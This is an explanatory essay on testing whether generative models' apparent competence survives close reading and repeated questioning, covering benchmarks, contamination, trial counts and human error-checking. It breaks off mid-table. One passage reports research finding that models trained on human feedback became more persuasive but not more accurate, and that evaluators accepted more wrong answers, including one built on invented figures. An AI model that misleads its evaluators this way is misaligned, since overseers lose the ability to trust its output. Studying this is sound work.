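# Testing whether a generative model's apparent competence survives close inspection and repeated questioning

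## What a first impression can and cannot show

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or video in response to an instruction. Some of the work these models produce now matches that of research mathematicians. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how reliably models do easy things, mentions two examples. One is computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a reported formalization in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how the prime numbers are spread. The paper also includes a picture of coffee mugs. When asked how many of the mugs in front have no steam coming off them, models from several companies fail to give the correct answer, which is four.

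Someone who had seen only the mathematics, or only the mugs, would misjudge what these programs can do. *Apparent competence* is the ability a model seems to have from a quick look at a few of its outputs. It often survives slow reading and further questions, but sometimes it does not, and it may be impossible to tell which will happen from the first output.

### How the models produce output

A *prompt* is the instruction a user gives to a model. A language model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. A page of prose takes several hundred of these steps.

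The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of human writing and adjust its internal numbers at each position to make the token the writer used slightly more probable. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, gives a small example using the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia writes each solved puzzle as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop. The first 16 symbols give the starting board, and each later one names the tile that moves. A model that predicts the next symbol is then predicting the next move, and if it could do this for any scrambled board, it would arguably have learned to solve the puzzle.

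Training on prediction can produce real ability. To predict the next entry in a table of large numbers and their prime factors, a model would have to factor the numbers. But much prediction is easier. The layout of a legal memo and the even tone of an encyclopedia recur in millions of documents, while the fact needed to check a sentence in the memo may appear in two or three, or in none. Developers then train the model further, partly on human ratings of its answers, and polish can sway raters too. A model can therefore sound like an expert with or without an expert's knowledge, so sounding like one is weak evidence of that knowledge.

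Random picking explains why the same prompt can give different answers. If a model shown the picture of the mugs assigns a probability of 70% to "four", 20% to "five" and 10% to "three", it will print the right answer, "four", in about seven runs out of ten. One run of a model on a prompt is called a *rollout*, and a person who tries the prompt once sees only one rollout. A commenter under *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a forum post about an older OpenAI language model, repeatedly asked that model about the great-grandparents of the American president Warren Harding. Each of these replies looks like a remembered fact when seen alone, but they included Amos and Abigail Harding, Amos and Arvilla Harding, and the president's own parents, George Tryon Harding and Phoebe Dickerson.

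Each message in a conversation, whether from the user or the model, is a *turn*. The model normally receives the earlier turns as part of its input, so a wrong answer in the second turn is still part of the text it continues from in the fifth.

Many image models instead use diffusion. In training, developers add random noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the prompt steering each step. Different starting noise gives a different picture. The model learns shapes, textures and light this way, but no step in the process involves counting objects. 央视新闻's *AI画不对13个鸡蛋？* (2026), a Chinese state television report on a test that spread online in November 2026, describes users requesting thirteen eggs and often getting twelve, fifteen or sixteen. Two researchers in the report suggest that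 training pictures mostly show 12, 16 or 30 eggs because eggs usually come in boxes of those sizes, and that thirteen eggs cannot fill a neat rectangle because thirteen is prime. The report does not test these explanations, but they fit its advice to request eggs scattered on a table, or in rows of five, five and three.

### Competence and performance

The failure looks odd because a human painter who could render an egg that well could also count to thirteen. Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence*, which is having an ability, from *performance*, which is showing it on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky made this distinction for language in 1965. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence, for example, still knows the grammar. Someone can also perform well without being competent, as when a student passes an exam by memorising last year's answers.

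A short test is usually enough to judge what a person can do. Someone who explains a proof clearly and in their own words has almost always understood it, because a person has few other ways to produce the explanation. People also tend to acquire abilities in a familiar order, so a mathematics examiner doesn't check whether the candidate can count objects. Neither assumption holds for a model, which has been trained on more explanations than anyone could read. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, by the journalist Ananya, describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and other models of the time frequently gave wrong answers to questions about AI-generated texts and images. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI, who worked on the study, called this a paradox by human standards, since in people "understanding is a prerequisite" for producing correct text.

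Researchers mostly measure models with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The well-known MMLU benchmark has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, from anatomy to law. A benchmark score reflects far more than one output, but it measures only performance, and only on those tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned in a newsletter that Ananya quotes that a model can beat people on a benchmark named after a general ability without being better than them at that ability.

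Models' uneven performance across easy and hard tasks is called the "jagged frontier", and counting things in pictures has been one of their greater weaknesses. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contains 85 picture puzzles that require repeated looking, such as counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial view or following a rope through its crossings. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of the six models in the main comparison, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which then led most rankings for reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. Coding agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs solved between 24.7% and 50.6%. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), another test from July, the models' accuracy at counting objects, some of them hidden, fell from 31.5% with four to eight objects to 1.0% with 26 or more. People scored 82.1% across the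 whole counting task.

Newer models have since replaced the ones that produced those figures. By November, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of people in every category of the real-image part of *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement. On questions that depend on a distance in centimetres, it scored 85.6% against 71.3% for people. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. On the simulated part, people still led every model that had not had the paper's special training. People also had a specific weakness, scoring 54% on questions where an imagined movement changed which object was nearer. Every mistake they made there was the answer that had been right before the movement. The gap has narrowed in text too. The website for SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions that includes many trick questions, used to carry the claim that ordinary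 people beat every model, but that claim is now struck out. It was based on a human score of 83.7% from nine people.

A failure is no more reliable than a success as evidence of a model's competence. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that had learned to count up to 99 in text but had seen pictures of no more than 49 objects. It counted characters in text perfectly up to 99, but its counting in pictures broke down at 50 objects. Measurements inside the model indicated that the part that processes images still captured the objects. The model failed to convert that quantity into the right number word. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) finds a similar problem, using small classifiers to try to read the true count from a model's internal activity.

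A model's first result also depends on the tools it has. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), one mid-range model that had guessed at the number of dots in a picture counted all fifty correctly once it had simple tools for marking the picture. Most of the other models did no better or got worse. It would have been wrong to conclude from the first attempt that the improved model could not count, though without the tools it would still have given users a wrong number.

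### From Clever Hans to GPT-3

The best-known case of mistaken competence is Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans did well only when the questioner knew the answer and stood in view. Questioners were unintentionally making tiny movements when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw them. He was remarkably good at reading people, not at arithmetic. Any number of further performances with a questioner who knew the answers would have left the audience just as impressed.

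In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for a keyword, applied a template attached to it, changed "my" to "your", and returned the result as a question or an invitation to go on. When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase. It stored no knowledge of families or unhappiness, yet some users confided in it, and Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, wanted him to leave the room while she used it. The therapist role helped a good deal, because a therapist can answer a question with a question without knowing anything about the subject. Researchers still use ELIZA as a baseline in experiments on whether people can tell a machine from a person.

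GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, wrote whole passages in the style of news stories and fantasy novels. The mathematician and writer Sarah Constantin read the published samples that month and found that they looked normal to anyone who skimmed, but that careful reading exposed contradictions. A news story about unicorns gave the animals one distinctive horn and then called them four-horned, and in a battle scene the morning mist cleared as the day turned to dusk. Constantin noticed that the reader's interest mattered as much as the text. A sample on Spanish history was obviously absurd, while one about video games, a subject Constantin did not care about, seemed fine. Some acquaintances could find nothing wrong even when Constantin told them to look for flaws. This is one reader's report on samples OpenAI had picked for their quality, but anyone can check the contradictions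 in the text.

Its successor GPT-3, from 2020, made fewer slips of that kind, and sceptics began testing it with questions. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, the model correctly answers that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight, but then says that a blade of grass has one. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and a colleague, David Bender, asked it questions that had no sensible answer. *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* reports that GPT-3 put the record for walking across the English Channel at 18 hours and 33 minutes and dated Egypt's second crossing of the Golden Gate Bridge to 13 October 2017. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" and concluded that no concepts lay behind them. He argued that most people never saw such failures because they asked questions that publicly available text already answered.

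*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* replied that nobody had told the model it could object to a question. When the prompt warned that some questions might be nonsense and gave "yo be real" as the response to them, GPT-3 rejected a number of absurd questions. One commenter compared its earlier answers to those of a student bluffing through an exam. Another answered that the warning gave too much away, since someone who knows what a bridge and a country are doesn't need to be told that the question is silly. The transcripts don't clearly support either side. In one by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster, but "I don't know" when asked whether a person can put a tomato on top of a driver's licence. Hofstadter's questions showed that GPT-3 would produce a fluent, specific answer whether or not one existed, but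 they could not show that it was unable to tell sense from nonsense, because a different prompt brought out some of that ability.

Commenters under the same post reported that ChatGPT, released in late 2022, could already handle Hofstadter's examples, and current models handle most questions of that sort. Many models still had more trouble with subtler nonsense in 2026. Arena, a site that compares AI models, describes a set of 100 nonsensical questions that combine real terms from medicine, law, finance, physics and software. The 88 model configurations tested clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions.

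### Looking harder and asking for more

Constantin read a single text slowly. This is *close scrutiny*, which means examining one output more slowly or in more detail. It can find errors such as a one-horned animal with four horns or a box of thirteen eggs that holds fifteen. It works on any existing output, even if the examiner never saw the prompt. It rarely catches a false statement that is internally consistent, such as a plausible but wrong pair of great-grandparents, unless the examiner looks the matter up. The examiner also can't tell from one flawless output how often the same prompt would have produced a bad one.

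The commenter who kept asking about Harding's family used another method, collecting more outputs that ought to agree. A tester can repeat a question, change details that should not affect the answer, or use *sequential scrutiny*, which means asking a series of connected questions in which later ones depend on earlier ones. Disagreement exposes an error even when the tester does not know the correct answer. The commenter could have known without opening a biography that the three sets of names could not all be right. Agreement does not rule out an error, however. If an image model draws twelve eggs on every attempt, the tester still has to count them to check whether the number is correct.

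## Setting up the test: the claim, the comparison and the number of trials

A claim about a model can be tested only if it specifies a task and a result that would show the claim to be wrong. A lawyer who has watched a model summarise two leases may conclude that it "understands contracts", but that specifies neither. A testable version might be that, given an English-language commercial lease of up to 40 pages, the model can state when the tenant can end the lease early, how much notice the tenant must give, what the tenant must pay and what other conditions apply. The claim would also include an error limit, such as fewer than 1% of these answers being wrong.

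This claim doesn't cover drafting, negotiation or any other kind of contract, so a good result would not be evidence of how well the model handles them. The claim also needs a definition of a wrong answer, because the model might, for example, give the right notice period but cite the wrong clause. Such cases are hard to judge fairly once the tester has seen the answers, because a tester who already likes the model can find a reason to excuse each bad one.

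*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run any tests. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), says the definition should cover what the test excludes and which component skills it involves. It also recommends preregistration, in which the team documents and approves its experiments, and even drafts its report, before it starts work with the model. According to *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026), evaluations of every kind often lack even a definition of what they measure.

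### Construct validity

Psychologists call an ability such as understanding contracts a *construct*, something nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea for psychological tests in 1955.

One way to check whether a benchmark measures the intended ability is to see which other benchmarks its scores correlate with. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics benchmarks as its example. If several of them measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (*convergent validity*). The scores should also correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). Without this second check, agreement among the mathematics tests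 might only mean that larger models score higher on everything.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well published benchmarks meet this standard. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, most of them from 2018 to 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. Then 29 experts in machine learning and language processing read those and kept 445 for full review.

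Almost every article reviewed had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the ability they measured, but 48% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% of the articles took all their questions from easily available datasets, and another 27% took some from them. Only 32% compared models with a human baseline, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These percentages are approximate because most articles had one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

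Choosing test questions because they are easy to get can distort a result in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score does not predict how well it will do with larger numbers. Leases from a law textbook would have a similar fault, because textbook writers choose documents that illustrate a point cleanly.

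The review makes eight recommendations. Testers should define the ability, separate it from other skills, choose questions that represent the whole task, and acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for the possibility that models have already seen the questions, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and explain why the test supports the claim.

Bean and colleagues work through these using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Its creators wrote the problems from scratch and realised that arithmetic slips could hide good reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would have built the calculator into the benchmark so that every model had it. They also note that the creators did no error analysis. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but are more cautious about treating it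 as a test of logical reasoning. In the lease test, a wrong date might come from misreading a clause or from miscounting months. A few extra questions on date arithmetic alone would help to distinguish the two.

### How people extrapolate from a few answers

Most people deciding where to use a model have no benchmark for the job, so they try a few questions and guess how it would do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this pattern of guessing the *human generalization function*. It gives a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after they have seen its answer to another.

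To measure how seeing one answer changes people's expectations of a language model, researchers asked people online how likely a model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change it. BERT's predictions suggest that people react more to failures than to successes. The average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

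A stronger model can do worse under these conditions, as Vafa and colleagues show with two imaginary models. Both answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who tries the first model learns to give it only arithmetic, so every answer is right. A user who sees the second do arithmetic and multivariable calculus may reasonably trust it with all of mathematics. If that user's questions are split evenly among arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, a third of the answers will be wrong.

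The researchers then looked for this effect in eight real models. Their score gives credit for trusting a model's right answers and doubting its wrong ones. If *b* is the probability a person gives to the model being right, a right answer earns *b* and a wrong answer earns α × (1 − *b*), where α reflects how harmful mistakes are. Someone who uses a model when they are at least 50% sure of it has an α of 1, and someone who insists on 99% has an α of 99. With scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, GPT-4 came first at the 50% threshold, with 0.569. At the 99% threshold it came last, with 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B came first, with 0.392.

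That reversal is small and is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, with beliefs supplied by BERT. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers. The figures for GPT-4 and Alpaca both imply that people were, on average, a little over 60% confident in wrong answers. So the experiment is better evidence that people trusted all of these models too much than that they trusted GPT-4 in particular. The models are also old now, and each person saw only one answer before judging.

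Results from newer models support the broader warning. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) analysed the results of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Some of the labels may be poor even for people, but the result is still a good reason to sample from everything users will give a model, including the parts that seem too easy to need checking.

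### Choosing the comparison

If the model gets 2% of the lease questions wrong, whether that is good depends on how often the people who now do the work get them wrong. A human baseline should come from those people, working on the same leases and questions with the same reference materials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for reporting the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they had. It also calls for reporting any differences between the human test and the model's, since these can make the comparison unfair to either side. The baseline also needs enough people, which is a problem for SimpleBench's old human score because it came from only nine.

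A *control condition* is a version of the test that changes only the thing being studied. The Winograd Schema Challenge, an early test of common sense, shows why one is useful. In one item, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" either removed or repaired. The model must say whether "it" is the tree or the roof. But texts mention repaired roofs far more often than repaired trees, so a model could choose the likelier pairing without reasoning about the situation. In a 2021 study that Ananya describes, Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave the language model RoBERTa nonsensical versions of the sentences, which people would not be expected to answer correctly. RoBERTa still got at least 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing. It had scored above 80% on the real test in some cases, and the control result suggests that word associations accounted for part of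 that score.

The lease test could use a similar control by asking the same questions without the lease. If the model often gives the right notice period anyway, the leases are too standard for the test to show that it read them. Other claims need different controls. Researchers who split a task over several messages also send all the pieces in one message, a control known as CONCAT, to check whether the splitting itself hurts performance.

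The tester also has to fix conditions such as the model's version, the prompt, any tools, and how much computation the model may use for reasoning. The right choices depend on the claim. A test of the best a model can do may use a prompt tuned to that model, while a test of what the law firm's staff will get should use the staff's own prompts and settings.

### Questions the model has not seen

A model's training data may include the test questions, or close copies of them. This is called *contamination*, and it makes a score hard to interpret, as a leaked exam paper would. It can happen unintentionally, because developers collect training text from the web, where many benchmarks are public. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included parts of two benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP. Bean and colleagues report that models' scores dropped significantly when researchers replaced GSM8K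 with new questions of the same kind, so contamination had probably raised the original scores.

The simplest protection is to write new questions and keep them private. For the lease test, testers could use recently signed, unpublished leases, with the client's permission. Testers who must use public questions can alter the rule behind them so that a remembered answer is wrong. Ananya describes a test in which GPT-4 had to add 27 and 62 in base 9, where the answer is 100, not the familiar 89. GPT-4 did much worse in base 9 than in ordinary arithmetic, though still better than chance. Base 9 is also harder for people, so a lower score does not prove that a model had merely memorised ordinary sums.

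Private questions can leak during the test, since the tester normally has to send them to the developer's computers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that runs the test inside a cryptographically protected environment. Google cannot see the questions, and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights, the internal numbers adjusted during training. OpenMined, whose software ran the pilot, identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small and now rather old. The arrangement keeps the questions secret from then on, but it cannot show that the model had never been exposed to similar ones.

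Testers can also spoil their own questions by tuning the prompt on them. If someone rewrites the prompt until the model does well on 50 leases, its score on those leases will overstate how well it does on other leases. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. It suggests using two to five items for first experiments, a larger set for tuning the prompt, and a separate set that nobody looks at until the final run. As a starting point, it recommends putting 70–80% of the items in the tuning set and 20–30% in the final set, but adds that the absolute numbers matter more. The final set for the lease test needs enough leases to support the 1% claim.

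### How many trials

If a model fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Any higher failure rate would make that result even less likely. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

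| Independent trials, all clean | Chance of this if the true failure rate is 1% | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 30 | 74% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | practically zero | 0.1% |

If a model passes all 300 trials, the result supports the claim that its failure rate is below about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact minimum as 299 trials. Ten good answers are compatible with a model that fails a quarter of the time, and most people form an opinion after asking for fewer than ten.

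The tester should also decide in advance what to conclude if there are failures. With a true failure rate of 1%, 300 trials would produce three failures on average, and seven or more less than 5% of the time. Seven or more failures would therefore count clearly against the lease claim, while one to six would leave it unproven. Requiring a perfect run is demanding, since even a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would complete 300 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. A tester who wants to allow one failure and still claim "below 1%" needs about 475 trials. The tester must make that choice before starting, because adding trials until the results look good will eventually pass some models that should fail.

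The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical studies, gives the same 3/*n* rule but first raises the question of how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If a grader catches only half of the model's wrong answers, 300 trials with no detected failures support only the claim that the model's failure rate is below about 2%.

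### When 300 answers count as 75

The lease test asks four questions about each lease, so a tester could collect 300 answers from 75 leases. These are not 300 independent trials, because a model may get all four answers about a lease wrong if it misreads the definitions on page 2, or all four right if the lease is clearly drafted. In the extreme case, where the four answers are always all right or all wrong, the last three add no information. The tester then has 75 observations, and if the model makes no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is 3/75, or 4%.

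Most cases lie in between. A standard approximation divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers are equivalent to 120 independent ones, and the limit is 2.5%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on real benchmarks using Anthropic's models. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and allowing for the grouping made the standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty, about three times as large. For MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, it was nearly twice as large. For RACE-H, another reading test with several questions per passage, it grew by only about 10%. Miller's method estimates the correlation from the scores, so it doesn't work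 after a run with no errors, when every score is the same. Unless earlier tests give a reliable estimate, it is safer to count leases instead of answers.

A better design would ask one randomly chosen question about each of 300 leases, although somebody would have to work out the correct answers for four times as many documents. Even then, the leases may fall into groups. If most follow three law firms' standard forms, for example, the test contains far fewer than 300 different problems.

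Asking about the same 75 leases repeatedly has a similar limit. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions like them. More rollouts per lease can make the estimate of the first very precise, but the estimate of the second also depends on which leases the tester chose. In Miller's example, where the questions are spread evenly from very easy to very hard, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third and answering four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

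Comparing two models, or a new version with an old one, takes more questions than many people expect. Both should answer the same questions, so that the tester can compare them item by item. If *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting and *v* is the variance of the item-by-item differences, the test needs about 7.85 × *v* / *d*² independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With a variance of 1/9, which Miller considers reasonable, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions. In another of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions and one answer to each could reliably detect a difference only if it was at least about 13 points. With ten answers per question, that minimum fell to 7.5 points.

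## Checking text and code beyond a first reading

A run of 300 correct answers supports a claim about a model only if the person marking them can recognise a wrong one. Fluent writing makes this difficult, and several experiments have measured the effect. Most of them used models that are now obsolete, but they tested human readers, who have changed much less than the models.

### What readers notice first

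Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, recruited 780 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read five passages from stories, local news or recipes, cut off soon after 100 words, and judged whether a human or a machine had written each one. Readers who saw a mixture of human and GPT-2 text were right 57.9% of the time. Those who saw human and GPT-3 text were right 49.9% of the time, the same as guessing, although about half of their answers were "definitely" rather than "possibly".

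The researchers sorted the reasons behind 150 of the answers about GPT-3. Nearly half concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and a quarter concerned content. Some readers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a machine, others as a sign of a person.

Brief training helped a little. Among 1,170 new readers, written advice raised accuracy to 52%, practice at comparing pairs of texts raised it to 53%, and three practice texts with explanations raised it to 55%, the only statistically significant gain. Half of the reasons given by readers who had the practice texts concerned content, but these readers still misjudged almost half of the texts.

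Form can also mislead people when they judge how good a text is rather than guess who wrote it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained open models, including Meta's LLaMA, on tens of thousands of ChatGPT's answers. About 70 Mechanical Turk workers then compared these copies with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

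However, the copies did not improve on any of the tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the largest LLaMA model in the study scored 20% before this training and 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

The copies had learned how ChatGPT's answers look. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time and the trained copy did so 81% of the time, about as often as a second answer from ChatGPT itself. Asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. The raters had some grounds for their votes, since the copies followed instructions much better than the original models. But a vote for the better answer reflects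 everything a reader likes about it, and accuracy may be a small part of that.

People might do better if their only job were to find errors and they were paid more for finding them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested roughly this. Thirty-five experienced readers saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students who could program had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and they could run it. Both groups were paid more for correct decisions.

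Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers usually train a second model to predict people's ratings and then adjust the first model to get high predicted ratings. The models became hardly any more accurate, but human evaluators approved their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On reading-comprehension questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, evaluators accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers before it and 65% to 70% after. For wrong programs, the acceptance rate rose from 30% to 48%.

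It is doubtful that ordinary RLHF caused the change on the reading task. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code. The training software had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples they looked at no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model could not learn to answer correctly, so it is not surprising that it learned to be persuasive. In the one setting they re-ran, with the bugs fixed and a newer model, the training appeared to improve accuracy greatly. They did not re-run the programming experiment, and they do not question the general claim that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

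Even before the training, evaluators choosing between two answers accepted more than 40% of the wrong ones, when tossing a coin would have accepted half. These questions were probably harder than average, since the model got them wrong both before and after the training, but people most need a reliable check on hard questions.

### What to check, and in what order

Slow reading works better with a list of things to look for. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) provides one, called Scarecrow, based partly on problems that ordinary readers pointed out in pilot studies. It has ten categories. Five concern language: bad grammar, straying from the prompt, repetition, self-contradiction and incoherence. Three concern facts: bad arithmetic, false general knowledge and violations of common sense. The other two mark places where a reader would need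 a search engine or specialist knowledge.

Workers first took paid training and had to score at least 90 out of 100 on a test. For each problem they found, they marked the smallest stretch of text that contained it, chose a category and a severity, and explained what was wrong. Ten workers checked each of about 1,300 news paragraphs, and together they marked more than 41,000 stretches.

This method showed clear differences between GPT-3's writing and human writing, which Clark and colleagues' untrained readers had been unable to tell apart. But the differences depended on GPT-3's settings. When it always picked the most likely next token, with a penalty for repeating words, workers marked about as few errors in its paragraphs as in human ones. Without the penalty, it did worse than the larger of the two GPT-2 models in the study.

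Even a trained reader with a good list misses most problems. On average, one worker marked only 14% of the words that at least one of the other nine had marked as bad arithmetic, 9% of those marked as self-contradiction, and 3% of those marked as false general knowledge. Some of the gap is due to disagreement about what counts as an error, but Dou and colleagues found that most of the marked problems were real. Adding readers helps a great deal. If each reader independently has a 20% chance of noticing a particular error, the chance that at least one of *k* readers notices it is 1 − 0.8ᵏ, which is 49% for three readers and 89% for ten.

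Few documents get ten readers, but one person can make up for some of this by reading the text several times and looking for one kind of problem each time. Suppose a model has written a memo about a lease. According to the memo, the tenant can leave on 31 March 2028 by giving six months' notice under clause 14.2, so the landlord must receive the notice by 31 October 2027.

The examiner checks individual facts and sources first, because the rest of the memo depends on them. This means listing every name, date, amount, quotation and reference, and looking each one up. If the memo cites clause 14.2 as requiring six months' notice, the examiner checks both that the clause exists and that it requires six months. In a long document the examiner may have to check a random sample, but even if 30 facts out of 30 are correct, up to about 10% of the rest could still be false. Having many facts to look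 up is not a bad sign in itself, since human-written paragraphs had the most passages that needed a search in Dou and colleagues' data.

The next step is to look for contradictions. Contradictory statements may be pages apart, so it helps to copy every statement about the same thing, such as the notice period, into one place. A model that contradicts itself more often than another is not necessarily worse. Dou and colleagues found more self-contradiction in the text of larger models than in that of the smallest, whose writing was often too incoherent to contradict itself.

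The memo could pass both checks and still be wrong. The end of October is only five months before 31 March, so the deadline does not follow from the notice period even if the memo describes clause 14.2 correctly. To catch this kind of mistake, the examiner can stop at each "so" or "therefore", cover up the conclusion, and work out what the earlier statements support.

One of the wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how easily a reader can skip checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The question was about redirecting money to open-access journals. The model's answer was that publishers would end up with more funds, supported by invented figures for the billions that open access would add to national economies. One evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. But a gain to a country's economy is not income for its publishers, so a reader could see without looking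 anything up that the argument would fail even if the figures were real.

Last, someone should use the work for its purpose. A colleague who has never seen the lease could try to draft the notice from the memo, and might discover that the memo doesn't explain where to send it. A cook can try a recipe, and a proof checker such as Lean can go through a formal proof line by line. This is particularly good at exposing omissions, which are easy to miss when checking what is on the page.

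### Trying out research ideas

A research idea can pass every check on paper and still fail when someone tries it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how experts' opinions of ideas changed after someone had tried them. They started with ideas for research on language models that experts had rated in an earlier experiment. Human researchers had written some, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the others. Neither the raters nor anyone in the later stages knew which were which.

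Si and colleagues randomly assigned the ideas to 43 experienced researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying one out and then wrote a short paper about it. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and the code. The average scores, out of 10, were:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
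|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
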